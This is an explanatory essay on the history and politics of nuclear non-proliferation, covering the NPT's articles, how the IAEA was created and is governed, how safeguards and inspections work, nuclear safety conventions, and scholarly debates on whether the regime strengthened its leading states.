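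On 24 August 1967 the superpowers submitted separate drafts with matching texts, and on 11 March 1968 they submitted a joint draft. The committee forwarded it without clearly endorsing it. After further revisions, the General Assembly approved the treaty on 12 June. Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and more than 50 other states signed it when it opened for signature on 1 July. It entered into force in March 1970.

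### The exchange of duties

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Five of its articles set out what nuclear-weapon states and the treaty's other members owe each other.

- **Article I** forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. They also may not help other states to make or acquire them.
- **Article II** forbids all other members to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons.
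- **Article III** requires the members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on their civil nuclear material. No member may supply such states with fissile material, or equipment for producing it, unless safeguards apply.
- **Article IV** protects the right to civil nuclear energy. All members undertake to facilitate the exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful use, and have a right to take part in it, as NTI summarises.
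- **Article VI** commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

Articles I and II set out the bargain Aiken offered in 1958, and Article III resembles the supervision he proposed in his September speech. Articles IV and VI give states without nuclear weapons something more in return. Washington had granted access to civil nuclear technology country by country. Article IV turned that access into a general claim, although it did not oblige any supplier to make a particular sale.

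The treaty's duties are firmer for states without nuclear weapons than for states with them. Inspectors can check the civil nuclear material of a state that has renounced the bomb, but Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament and provides no inspectors. The treaty also doesn't provide for anyone to check that nuclear-weapon states keep their promise under Article I, the weakness Aiken had acknowledged in 1958.

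### What Ireland gained

Ireland gained influence at the UN, mainly over its agenda. Non-proliferation had come up in earlier disarmament debates, and India claimed to have raised it in 1956, but the UN first considered it as a separate question when Aiken submitted his draft. He could not make any state comply, because the Assembly's resolutions were only recommendations. Even after 68 states voted in favor in 1959, a ten-nation committee did not discuss the subject.

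It is harder to know whether the treaty would have happened without him. Before the 1961 resolution passed, both superpowers' own disarmament declarations had mentioned possible early steps against the spread of nuclear weapons. Ronan thought this improved Ireland's chances of getting a stronger text. Ireland's clearest contribution was wording that both superpowers could accept when they agreed on little else.

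Aiken understood that the treaty depended on the nuclear powers. His government left the detailed negotiations in Geneva to them, and in 1968 he opposed delaying the treaty over finer points once the superpowers had agreed. Ireland became the first country to ratify it.

Even after the superpowers agreed on the treaty, important states opposed it or had too many reservations to sign in July 1968, according to the National Security Archive's *40th Anniversary of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2008). Two of the five nuclear-weapon states, France and China, did not join until 1992.

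## What can the IAEA require of states, and who controls it?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty assigned inspections to the IAEA, which had already existed for a decade. The agency's Statute, its founding charter, dates from 1956 and imposes few duties on member states. They must pay a share of the agency's costs, but they have to accept inspections or safety rules only if they receive help through the agency or agree to them separately, as the treaty's members without nuclear weapons have done.

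### The Statute negotiations, 1954–1956

The best account of the negotiations is Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the agency's official history. Fischer helped negotiate the Statute and then worked for the IAEA for more than two decades, so he knew the subject first-hand but was not a neutral observer.

The United States sent Moscow an outline of the agency in March 1954. Soviet leaders wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov protested to John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, that the plan would spread weapon-grade material around the world. Gerard Smith, a US official, had to explain to Dulles that Molotov understood the technology better than Dulles did. When Soviet officials asked how Washington would stop the spread, the Americans could answer only that "ways could be found".

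The United States decided to go ahead without the Soviet Union. In early 1955 it worked on a draft with Britain, France and five uranium producers: Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. They planned to set up the agency first and invite other states afterwards.

In July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks. It did not want the United States to dominate civil nuclear energy worldwide, and it saw the agency as a source of political influence and scientific contacts. It offered 50 kilograms of uranium-235 as a token of good faith. The United States offered 5,000 kilograms the following year.

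American officials also had doubts. Nobody knew whether safeguards would work, and some estimates of the number of inspectors needed for a single plant were extremely high. John Hall, who ran the international division of the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the United States should drop Atoms for Peace altogether. He concluded that it should not, because doing so would embarrass Eisenhower and leave the market to suppliers who worried less about nuclear proliferation.

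The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined the drafting group in February 1956. The United States proposed detailed safeguards modelled on the inspection clauses in its own bilateral agreements, which set its terms of sale. Its proposals became the core of the Statute's article on safeguards. Most of the bilateral agreements also provided for the IAEA to take over the inspections eventually.

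India led the resistance. Its chief negotiator, the physicist Homi Bhabha, objected to safeguards on natural uranium because they would apply to countries that imported it but not to those with their own deposits. He also objected to inspecting plutonium made from supplied uranium and anything made with that plutonium. A country that accepted help at the start of its nuclear programme might then never be free of inspectors.

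Bhabha's third objection was to a clause that would have let the agency take custody of plutonium a state did not immediately need. He said this would put countries that accepted help under the power of "23 gentlemen in Vienna", meaning the planned Board of Governors. Roehrlich, in *The Cold War, the developing world*, finds that many developing countries argued more broadly that the agency must not institutionalise "atomic colonialism". Their argument had merit, because the Statute imposed inspections on states that needed help but not on those that supplied it. But India also had a practical interest in weak safeguards, since it planned to run its CIRUS reactor on natural uranium.

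France, which resented American efforts to keep it from getting the bomb, shared India's objection to safeguards on natural uranium. The Soviet Union had supported strict safeguards in principle in 1955 but was less enthusiastic a year later. With British and Canadian support, the United States defeated most attempts to weaken the text.

India won some concessions. The agency's inspection rights apply only "to the extent relevant to the project or arrangement", a phrase that India introduced. France and Switzerland devised a compromise on plutonium, under which a state may keep what it needs for research and for reactors it already has or is building. The state deposits only the excess with the agency, which must return it promptly if the state requests it for those same uses.

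Eighty-two states met in New York in September 1956 to settle the final text of the IAEA's statute. The drafting group's rules favoured its own draft by requiring a two-thirds majority for any amendment. Thailand proposed that a state could ask the agency to inspect any of its nuclear activities. Fischer believes the United States inspired the proposal. Some delegates thought it naive because they could not imagine a government inflicting inspections on itself. The clause later became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

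Eighty-one states approved the Statute in October 1956. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official who took part in the talks, thought their success was the most significant thing about them, according to the University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA*. The agency was quite different from the one Eisenhower had proposed. Fischer writes in *Looking back* that when it opened, there was no early prospect of it carrying out any of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind.

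### The Board of Governors

The 35-member Board of Governors runs the agency. It approves safeguards agreements, appoints the director general and decides whether a state has broken its commitments. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, meets once a year and has much less power. If the Conference objects to the budget, for example, it can only send the budget back to the Board with recommendations.

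India proposed the formula for choosing the Board. The outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight regions has no member among the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that region. In practice this produces 13 designated members (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, with quotas for each region. In September 2026 it chose 11 states, including Angola, Brazil, Malaysia and Sweden (Kommersant, *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих*, 2026).

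The formula names no countries, but everyone in 1956 understood that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada would take the top places. India also secured a lasting seat. By 1997, when Fischer's history came out, South Africa was the only state to have lost such a seat, and it was off the Board from 1977 to 1995.

A designated seat is permanent but carries no extra votes. The United States has one vote out of 35 and no veto, and under the IAEA's Statute a simple majority of those voting decides most questions.

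| Decision | Who takes it | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that a state has broken its safeguards agreement | Board | Simple majority |
| Appointing the director general | Board, with the General Conference's approval | Two-thirds of the Board |
| Setting the budget | Board, then General Conference | Two-thirds in each |
| Suspending a member | General Conference, if the Board recommends it | Two-thirds |
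| Amending the Statute | General Conference, then national ratification | Two-thirds, then two-thirds of all members |
| Imposing UN sanctions | UN Security Council | Nine of 15, with no veto |

When the Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the Statute requires the Board to call on the state to remedy the breach and to report it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Board can also cut off assistance and ask the state to return equipment. These penalties only hurt a state that depends on the agency for help, so a serious case goes to the Security Council.

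The IAEA's duty to report to the Security Council came from a Soviet proposal. It gave the Soviet Union a veto over punishment, which Baruch's plan had been designed to prevent. The other four permanent members, including the United States, can also veto punishment of themselves and their allies.

The Board's vote on Iran in June 2025 shows the difference between finding a breach and acting on it. The Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran had broken its obligations. In September 2026 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, reminded the General Conference that the Board had taken the step needed to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026). By then inspections in Iran had almost stopped.

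### Who pays

The IAEA's regular budget covers salaries, meetings and inspections. Members pay for it on a scale modelled on the UN's. The UN scale for 2025 to 2027 assigns 22 per cent to the United States and about 20 per cent to China. The American share of the IAEA budget has usually been higher, at around a quarter, because the two organizations' memberships differ and poorer states receive discounts.

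Members that pay more do not get more votes, but a member can lose its vote once it owes as much as its contributions for the previous two years. Blocking a budget increase takes 12 votes if all 35 Board members vote, so a few large contributors would need allies to do it.

Voluntary contributions pay for technical cooperation, the agency's programme of training, equipment and expert help, which was worth about $60 million a year by the mid-1990s. The programme matters most to developing countries, many of which have little to inspect. The rich countries that fund it can therefore put pressure on developing countries, but they also need to keep it going if they want those countries to support safeguards.

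### One plant under safeguards

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in its civil programme. This includes, for example, the highly enriched uranium at a plant that turns it into fuel for research reactors.

The state first sends the agency the plant's design. Inspectors visit to check that it is accurate, and the agency and the state agree where material will be measured as it enters, moves through and leaves the plant. The operator then keeps accounts of every container, and the state uses these accounts to send the agency regular reports. The agency compares them with reports from the countries that shipped the uranium or received the fuel.

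Inspectors cannot be everywhere, so they fix seals to containers that should stay closed and install cameras where somebody could remove material. If a seal is broken, inspectors have to measure the contents again, though the break does not prove theft. In 2025 the agency verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also collected nearly 1,000 samples and carried out nearly 3,000 field checks.

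About once a year the plant stops work and its staff measure everything on site. Inspectors choose containers at random, weigh them, measure their radiation and send some samples to the agency's laboratories in Austria. Then they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments and waste − closing stock

Here are two invented years at the plant, in kilograms of uranium-235:

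| | Ordinary year | Suspicious year |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| Received | 300.0 | 300.0 |
| Shipped as fuel | 320.0 | 320.0 |
| Measured waste | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Closing stock according to the books | 178.0 | 178.0 |
| Closing stock as measured | 177.4 | 151.0 |
| **Material unaccounted for** | **0.6** | **27.0** |

No plant gets a difference of exactly zero, because scales and samples have errors and some uranium sticks to pipes. If the standard error of the whole calculation is 0.5 kilograms, a difference of 0.6 kilograms is unremarkable, but 27 kilograms is far too large to be a measurement error.

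It also exceeds a "significant quantity", the agency's term for roughly the amount of material from which a state might make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The threshold is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20 per cent or more). Some critics consider these amounts too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium. The agency uses these thresholds to plan its inspections, and a state can still be in breach if a smaller amount goes missing.

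The agency also aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month if the material is ready for use in a bomb. It allows three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium, because a state would need that much longer to turn them into a weapon.

In the suspicious year, inspectors would ask for an explanation, check the records and measure again. Most discrepancies turn out to be clerical or measuring errors. If this one was not, the inspectors would report to the director general, who would take the matter to the Board. It is enough that the agency cannot verify that the material is still in peaceful use; it does not have to prove that the state built a bomb or even tried to.

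The method works less well in very large plants. Suppose a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium from spent fuel each year, and the standard error of its annual balance is 1 per cent, or 80 kilograms, which is ten significant quantities. If the agency accepts false alarms in 5 per cent of years when nothing is diverted, it has a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss only if the loss is at least about 3.3 times the standard error. That is roughly 260 kilograms, enough for more than 30 bombs. In practice the agency calculates balances more often at such plants, keeps inspectors there and relies heavily on cameras and automatic monitors.

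### The Additional Protocol

The annual balance covers only material that the state declared, so a government could keep perfect accounts at one plant while secretly building another. The Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" connected with safeguarded material, but the comprehensive agreements drawn up from 1971 limited routine inspections to agreed points in declared plants. Industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan had worried about costs and commercial secrets.

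After inspectors found Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the Board first made more use of the powers it had, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a second agreement that a state can sign. It added three main things:

- **More information.** The state reports on uranium mines, on research into the fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, and on factories that make sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts. It also reports exports of such equipment.
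- **More access.** Inspectors can go to any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can also visit other places to resolve questions about the state's declarations.
- **Wider sampling.** Inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cloth at these places and look for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. Such traces can remain long after the material has gone.

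The protocol binds only the states that accept it. Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements in force during 2024, 137 also had a protocol, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025). For 75 of those, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, which covers secret activities as well as declared ones. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had anything else.

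Signing the protocol also does not guarantee access. Iran applied it voluntarily for some years and then stopped. In November 2026 the director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that the agency could no longer meet its safeguards duties in Iran, as reported in *UAEA Genel Direktörü Grossi, İran nükleer programında müzakerelere dönüş çağrısı yaptı* (2026).

### Voluntary offers by the nuclear-weapon states

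The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons. This makes some sense, since inspectors check that nobody is diverting material to bombs and the five nuclear-weapon states already make bombs lawfully. But it also spared those five states' civil industries a burden that their competitors had to bear. West German and Japanese firms complained about this during the treaty negotiations.

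President Lyndon Johnson answered this complaint in December 1967 by offering to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear facilities except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer, and France, the Soviet Union and China later did the same. The resulting "voluntary offer agreements" rest on the clause Thailand proposed in 1956.

Each of the five nuclear-weapon states gives the agency a list of plants eligible for inspection and can remove plants from it. The agency inspects only a few of them, because it has limited money and learns little about proliferation there. The United States also has an Additional Protocol, which entered into force in 2009 with a national security exemption. The exemption lets it keep inspectors out of any place it considers too sensitive, a right that states without nuclear weapons gave up.

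Johnson's offer required very little of the United States and removed an argument against the treaty in countries whose signatures Washington wanted. This helped American authority over other states. The system remained unequal, however, because a state without nuclear weapons cannot withdraw a plant from inspection when inspectors' questions become inconvenient.

### Why the safety standards are weaker

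The Statute also authorises the agency to write safety standards, which come in three levels. The Safety Fundamentals, a short document, sets out principles. The Safety Requirements describe what operators and regulators should achieve, and more than a hundred Safety Guides recommend ways to do it. One guide covers the design of a reactor core.

The standards bind the agency in its own laboratories and bind states in any project that receives the agency's help. For everything else they are recommendations, even where they use the word "shall". A state can ask the agency to apply them to its other activities, but cannot be forced to. Inspectors checking the fuel plant above could report missing uranium to the Board, but they would usually have no power to act if they noticed that its fire doors did not meet an IAEA safety guide.

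The drafters expected many states to get reactors and fuel through the agency, which would have given the standards much wider force. Instead, buyers mostly dealt directly with suppliers. Only Mexico and Yugoslavia arranged a power reactor as an agency project. Fischer writes that both wanted to distance themselves on paper from the actual supplier. The agency's part was a formality, and the fuel and equipment went straight from the manufacturer to the buyer.

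The standards still have influence because many national regulators copy them into their own rules, particularly in countries building their first reactor, and a lender or supplier can demand that a project meet them.

Fischer observes that governments with large nuclear industries kept the IAEA at a distance when things went well and accepted a larger role for it after accidents. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to some changes, and the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 led to more because its fallout crossed borders.

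### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

After Chernobyl, states negotiated the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which they adopted in 1994. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land and requires members to have an independent regulator, a licensing system and emergency plans. It leaves technical details to each country and has no inspectors.

The convention relies on peer review. Every three years, each member writes a report on how it is meeting its obligations. The other members read it and send written questions. At a meeting in Vienna, a small group of countries then discusses each report and notes good practices and problems that the country should work on. Three years later, the group's members can ask what the country did about the problems.

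A country that ignores the advice faces no penalty, and the discussions are confidential. Defenders argue that regulators admit more to colleagues in private than to an inspector who could punish them. The weakness is that each government writes its own report and can leave out what it wants to hide. Japan took part in these reviews for years before March 2011, when a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power plant and three reactors melted down. Poor protection against tsunamis and a regulator too close to the industry were among the causes.

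In December 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment that would require new plants to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid releases that would contaminate land outside the plant for a long time. Countries would also have to identify and make improvements to existing plants toward the same objective. The European Union, whose members supported a stricter rule, adopted a similar objective in a binding directive in July 2014.

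The clause on existing plants caused the most trouble. The United States had about 100 reactors, more than any other country, and most dated from the 1970s and 1980s. Upgrading them to a standard meant for new designs could be very expensive, and some might never meet it. American officials also objected to the procedure. An amendment would take effect only after three-quarters of the members had ratified it, and it would bind only those that had ratified it. This could take many years and leave countries with different obligations under the same treaty. The Americans argued that governments would improve safety faster by applying the lessons of Fukushima under the existing text.

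Russia also opposed the amendment, and other countries with older reactors had similar worries about cost. Some governments thought the Swiss wording was too vague to enforce. These objections were reasonable, but the argument about delay was partly self-fulfilling, because the amendment would be slow to take effect mainly if countries like the United States did not ratify it.

The members sent the proposal to a special conference in Vienna in February 2015, with Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador, as president. The Swiss lacked the consensus they wanted, and a vote that left out the largest nuclear countries would have achieved little. The conference instead unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which keeps the Swiss objective for new plants. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and timely "reasonably practicable" improvements.

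The declaration is not legally binding, although members agreed to report on it in their peer reviews. By weakening an international standard, the United States avoided a new obligation for its own industry and kept its authority to decide what its reactor owners must do. In 1956 it had fought to make safeguards stricter. Its position differed because safeguards mainly bound other countries, while the Swiss amendment would have bound American companies.

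### American leverage inside the agency

The United States has more influence in the IAEA than its single vote on the Board suggests, partly because of the money it contributes. From the mid-1980s the largest contributors, including the United States, kept the regular budget from growing faster than inflation, even as the agency acquired more plants to inspect. In 2003 the US government supported a substantial increase for safeguards, and the Board approved one. The United States also makes voluntary contributions, which it can direct towards the work it favours.

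The United States also has influence through its staff and technology. The first director general, Sterling Cole, was a former US congressman, and an American has usually headed the agency's management department. Since 1980 the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, has trained IAEA inspectors to measure nuclear material. The US government also supplies equipment and pays for experts to work in Vienna. This influence comes from shared methods and professional contacts, so it does not require staff to break the Statute's rule against taking instructions from any government. There is no reason to think that most of them break it.

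Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, became director general in 2009 with American support. A US diplomatic cable from that year, later published by WikiLeaks, reported that he had assured the Americans he was on their side over senior appointments and Iran. The cable is good evidence that the United States cared who held the post, but weaker evidence that Amano followed its wishes, since a newly elected director general has good reason to reassure the agency's largest contributor.

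The agency has no spies or satellites. It buys commercial satellite images, but to detect hidden activities it often depends on intelligence that governments choose to share. In 1993, for instance, American satellite photographs helped to persuade the Board that North Korea was concealing nuclear waste. A government that supplies intelligence can direct inspectors' attention towards its rivals and away from its friends, but it cannot decide what they find. In March 2003, for example, the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents Washington had cited about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries.

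In 1982 the United States used its most drastic means of influence over the IAEA when it suspended its participation and withheld money. Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor the year before, and Arab states wanted the agency to punish it. They did not have the two-thirds majority needed to suspend Israel, but rejecting its delegation's credentials took only a simple majority, and they won that vote at the General Conference by a margin of two. The American delegation walked out after the result.

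The United States returned to the agency early in 1983, after the director general, Hans Blix, confirmed that Israel was still a full member. The threat had worked in that nobody tried to exclude Israel again in the same way. But the United States had already lost the vote, and a longer absence would have left its seat on the Board empty while others decided what to inspect. It also could not easily replace the agency's inspectors with its own, though the agency would have struggled without American money.

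The United States has lost other contests. For 15 years it gathered enough votes to keep the People's Republic of China out of the seat held by the government in Taiwan. In 1971 the UN General Assembly recognised Beijing, and the IAEA's Board followed. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for ElBaradei but found too little support for replacing him, and eventually joined the other members in reappointing him. In 2009 the General Conference voted 49 to 45, against American opposition, to call on Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

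Press TV's *Iran wins IAEA General Committee seat* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Iran won a seat on the General Committee, which helps to organise the annual conference, despite American efforts to prevent it. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, and its source was Iran's mission in Vienna. Even if the account is accurate, the committee deals with procedure and has no say over inspections. The Board makes the decisions that matter most to Iran, and the United States has a permanent place there but still needs a majority.

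## Did the non-proliferation regime strengthen the states that led it?

The IAEA is one part of the non-proliferation regime, which also includes the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the supplier states' export controls. More than 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons, and nine have them today. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the number of nuclear-armed states low. Political scientists have long argued about whether the regime kept it low or whether the two countries' power would have achieved much the same without it.

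### Four explanations

John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) examines the international orders that winners build after major wars. A state at the height of its power can expect to decline. If it accepts limits on how it uses that power, weaker states have less to fear from its leadership, and the rules they agree to can keep serving its interests after it declines. If the non-proliferation regime works this way, the leading states should have accepted real limits, and the regime should hold up as their power fades.

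Lloyd Gruber takes a harsher view in *Ruling the World* (2000), which studies European monetary cooperation and the North American trade agreement. He argues that strong states can set up an arrangement without waiting for anyone else. Once it exists, staying out leaves other states worse off than before, so they join even if they would have preferred that it had never been created. Applied to nuclear weapons, his argument predicts reluctant members, penalties for outsiders and few concessions from the founders.

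Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, built a game-theoretic model in which most states would rather do without the bomb as long as their rivals do too. A few states want it regardless, and the superpowers have to coerce them, which is feasible only because there are so few. Each superpower also needs the other's help, because if only one disciplined its friends, the other could take advantage. The model predicts that both superpowers will act against states that break the rules or refuse to join.

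Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Nicholas Miller give most of the credit for the regime to the United States. Gibbons argues in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022) that states accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later additions to it because American diplomats tried to persuade them, and that persuasion worked best on states with close ties to the American-led order. Miller stresses the threat of sanctions. If either is right, we would expect the regime to weaken when the United States loses interest or has less to offer.

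### Who joined the treaty

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, worked out why the superpowers would use private deals alongside a treaty that offers everyone the same terms. In his model, every state has a price for giving up the bomb:

price = z − c − d

Here z is the intensity of the state's rivalry with a neighbour, c is the cost of building weapons, and d is the harm the treaty's founders will do to the state if it stays out.

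Suppose c is 3, d is 2, and three states have rivalries of 6, 7 and 12. They would then need benefits worth 1, 2 and 7 in return for restraint. A treaty on equal terms would have to offer each of them 7, or 21 in total. Separate deals would total only 10 but would take three negotiations. A treaty worth 2 to each state, plus a side deal worth 5 for the most threatened one, would total 11 and take two negotiations. If a state needs more than its restraint is worth to the founders, they leave it out and punish it.

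In Verdier's account, the treaty offered all members access to civil nuclear technology, and the most important side deals promised military protection. States at peace with their neighbours, such as Mexico, Peru and Senegal, ratified quickly in return for little more than the general offer. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

Verdier then tested the model on 157 countries, of which 151 had ratified. He estimated how various circumstances changed the rate at which countries that had not yet ratified did so.

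| Circumstance | Change in the rate of ratification |
|---|---|
| Long-running rivalry with a neighbour | −41% |
| Defence guarantee from the United States or the Soviet Union | +71% |
| Membership of the Rio Pact, which joins the United States and Latin American states | −57% |
| Income per person well above average (one standard deviation) | −35% |
| American aid well above average (one standard deviation) | +4% |
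| The years 1991–2002, compared with earlier years | +131% |

The number of states that had already ratified made no noticeable difference to whether a government joined, which counts against the idea that governments joined to conform. The Rio Pact result doesn't fit a theory based on guarantees, and Verdier has no ready explanation for it.

The guarantee figure also has two possible explanations. An ally under American protection needs its own bomb less, and it has more to lose by annoying Washington. Both applied to South Korea in the mid-1970s, when it planned to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. It gave up the plant after the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country.

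Coe and Vaynman studied the treaty negotiations and compiled a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They found support for their theory of superpower collusion, which they traced to the trouble each superpower had with a newly nuclear ally, the United States with France and the Soviet Union with China. Unlike earlier studies, theirs concluded that the regime had substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

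The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes this motive in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017). He argues that Moscow's main worry was always West Germany, and that Washington changed course once the Soviet Union could strike American cities, because sharing nuclear weapons with allies then became much riskier for the United States itself. If Nuti is right, the superpowers colluded because of the military balance between them, and another pair of rivals may not do the same. Julia Macdonald asks in the same forum whether China will want to cooperate with the United States as the Soviet Union did.

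### How much of it was American pressure?

Gibbons used interviews and archives to study how the United States dealt with individual states. She distinguishes routine diplomacy, personal appeals from national leaders, inducements such as nuclear assistance, and coercion. *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony* (Shaw, 2022) summarises her cases, including Cuba, which refused to join the treaty for more than three decades. In 2002 John Bolton, a State Department official, accused Cuba, without proof, of having a biological weapons programme that might lead the United States to attack. Cuba joined that year, and Gibbons thinks it did so because it feared an attack. The timing is consistent with her explanation but does not exclude other motives.

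The American campaign in 1995 to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely mattered more. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. Indonesia wanted to tie the extension to nuclear disarmament measures, including a test ban. American diplomats persuaded South Africa not to support Indonesia. This divided the non-aligned states, and the members extended the treaty without a time limit. According to Gibbons, whose book Craig, Amadae and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Roundtable Review 15-35*, the states without nuclear weapons received no legally binding commitments in return.

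Gibbons calls coercion rare, but Miller replies in the roundtable that he sees a great deal of it in her own chapters. For instance, the United States and Canada implied to Japan that it might lose nuclear supplies if it did not ratify the treaty. He adds that even a friendly appeal from an American president can carry a threat of worse relations. Miller seems right, and his point brings Gibbons closer to Gruber than her emphasis on persuasion suggests. Michal Onderco points out that her archives are mostly American and may understate what other governments did. He credits the European Union with much of the work of winning support for the 1995 extension.

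Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions work better than they appear to because governments that fear them do not start weapons programmes. Sanctions are therefore imposed mainly on governments that have already decided to accept them, and anyone who counts only those cases will mostly see failures. According to his figures, nearly a dozen weapons programmes began between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have begun since (Brown University, *Nicholas Miller*).

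The drop alone proves little, because many other things changed after 1980, including the number of states in the treaty. Miller's dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, has better evidence. It found that states dependent on the United States became less likely to seek nuclear weapons after Washington adopted its sanctions policies in the late 1970s, as one would expect if the threat of losing American support deterred them. But sanctions did little to stop programmes already under way.

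Gibbons also claims that the regime weakens whenever Washington gives it a low priority. Miller accepts that presidents Nixon and Reagan cared less about non-proliferation than other presidents did, but he finds no proof in her book that the regime suffered. Verdier offers some proof from the period between 1977 and 1991, when the United States tolerated Pakistan's weapons programme because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and the supplier states stopped coordinating their export controls. On average, fewer countries joined the treaty in those years.

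### What the leading states gave up and kept

| Concession | Cost to the leading states |
|---|---|
| Plans for a jointly operated NATO nuclear fleet | Modest, because American warheads stayed in Europe under American guard |
| Freedom to give allies nuclear weapons | Modest for the United States, whose own law already forbade it |
| Some nuclear sales | Considerable for exporters, since France dropped sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan |
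| A promise to negotiate on disarmament | Small in law, because Article VI has no deadline |

Giving up a sale could also be futile. After passing an export law in 1978, the United States stopped supplying fuel for the reactors it had sold to India at Tarapur, and in 1982 France agreed to supply the fuel instead.

The leading states kept their arsenals. The American stockpile fell from 31,255 warheads in 1967 to 3,748 in 2023, but mainly because of decisions in Washington and agreements with Moscow. The last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic weapons expired in February 2026. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, notes that the United States has approved almost a trillion dollars to modernise its nuclear forces. The nuclear-weapon states also kept their vetoes in the UN Security Council and considerable influence over who could buy nuclear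 technology.

This is why critics say the treaty permanently divides the world into nuclear "haves" and "have-nots". Seán MacEntee had made the same criticism within the Irish government in 1961. Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to India's prime minister, defended his country's 1998 nuclear tests as a rejection of "nuclear apartheid". In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

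Gibbons thinks the nuclear-weapon states should do more to disarm, because resentment will weaken the regime as American power declines. Miller objects that disarmament had little effect on states' decisions in the cases she studied. Both could be right, because governments that overlooked the lack of disarmament when Washington had plenty to offer may care more about it once Washington has less. So far the states that complain have stayed in the treaty but resisted additional duties. Egypt, for example, refuses the Additional Protocol. The treaty's review conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. In 2015 members disagreed over a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, and in 2022 Russia objected to wording about a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied.

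Ikenberry's theory only partly fits the non-proliferation regime. As it predicts, the United States made a favourable arrangement permanent in 1995, when its power was at its height. But it accepted only slight limits in exchange, which Gruber's theory explains better.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The treaty lets members sell nuclear equipment to a non-member as long as inspectors can check the items sold. The buyer could therefore run a secret or uninspected plant next to an inspected one. The United States and the Soviet Union closed this gap by demanding inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities. According to Verdier, they could insist on this because they had a near-monopoly on reactor fuel until 1977.

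India's 1974 nuclear test persuaded the United States and the Soviet Union that they needed other exporters to cooperate. In 1975 they began meeting in London with Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. This became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. It drew up a "Trigger List" of materials and equipment that members should export only if the buyer accepts safeguards. The group has no treaty and no inspectors. Each government applies the guidelines through its own law, and members change them only by consensus.

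The consensus soon broke down. The United States, Canada and Australia, which had most of the uranium for sale, wanted strict rules, while France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium wanted to build enrichment and reprocessing plants for foreign customers. The group did not meet for 13 years, and the Trigger List became outdated as the technology advanced.

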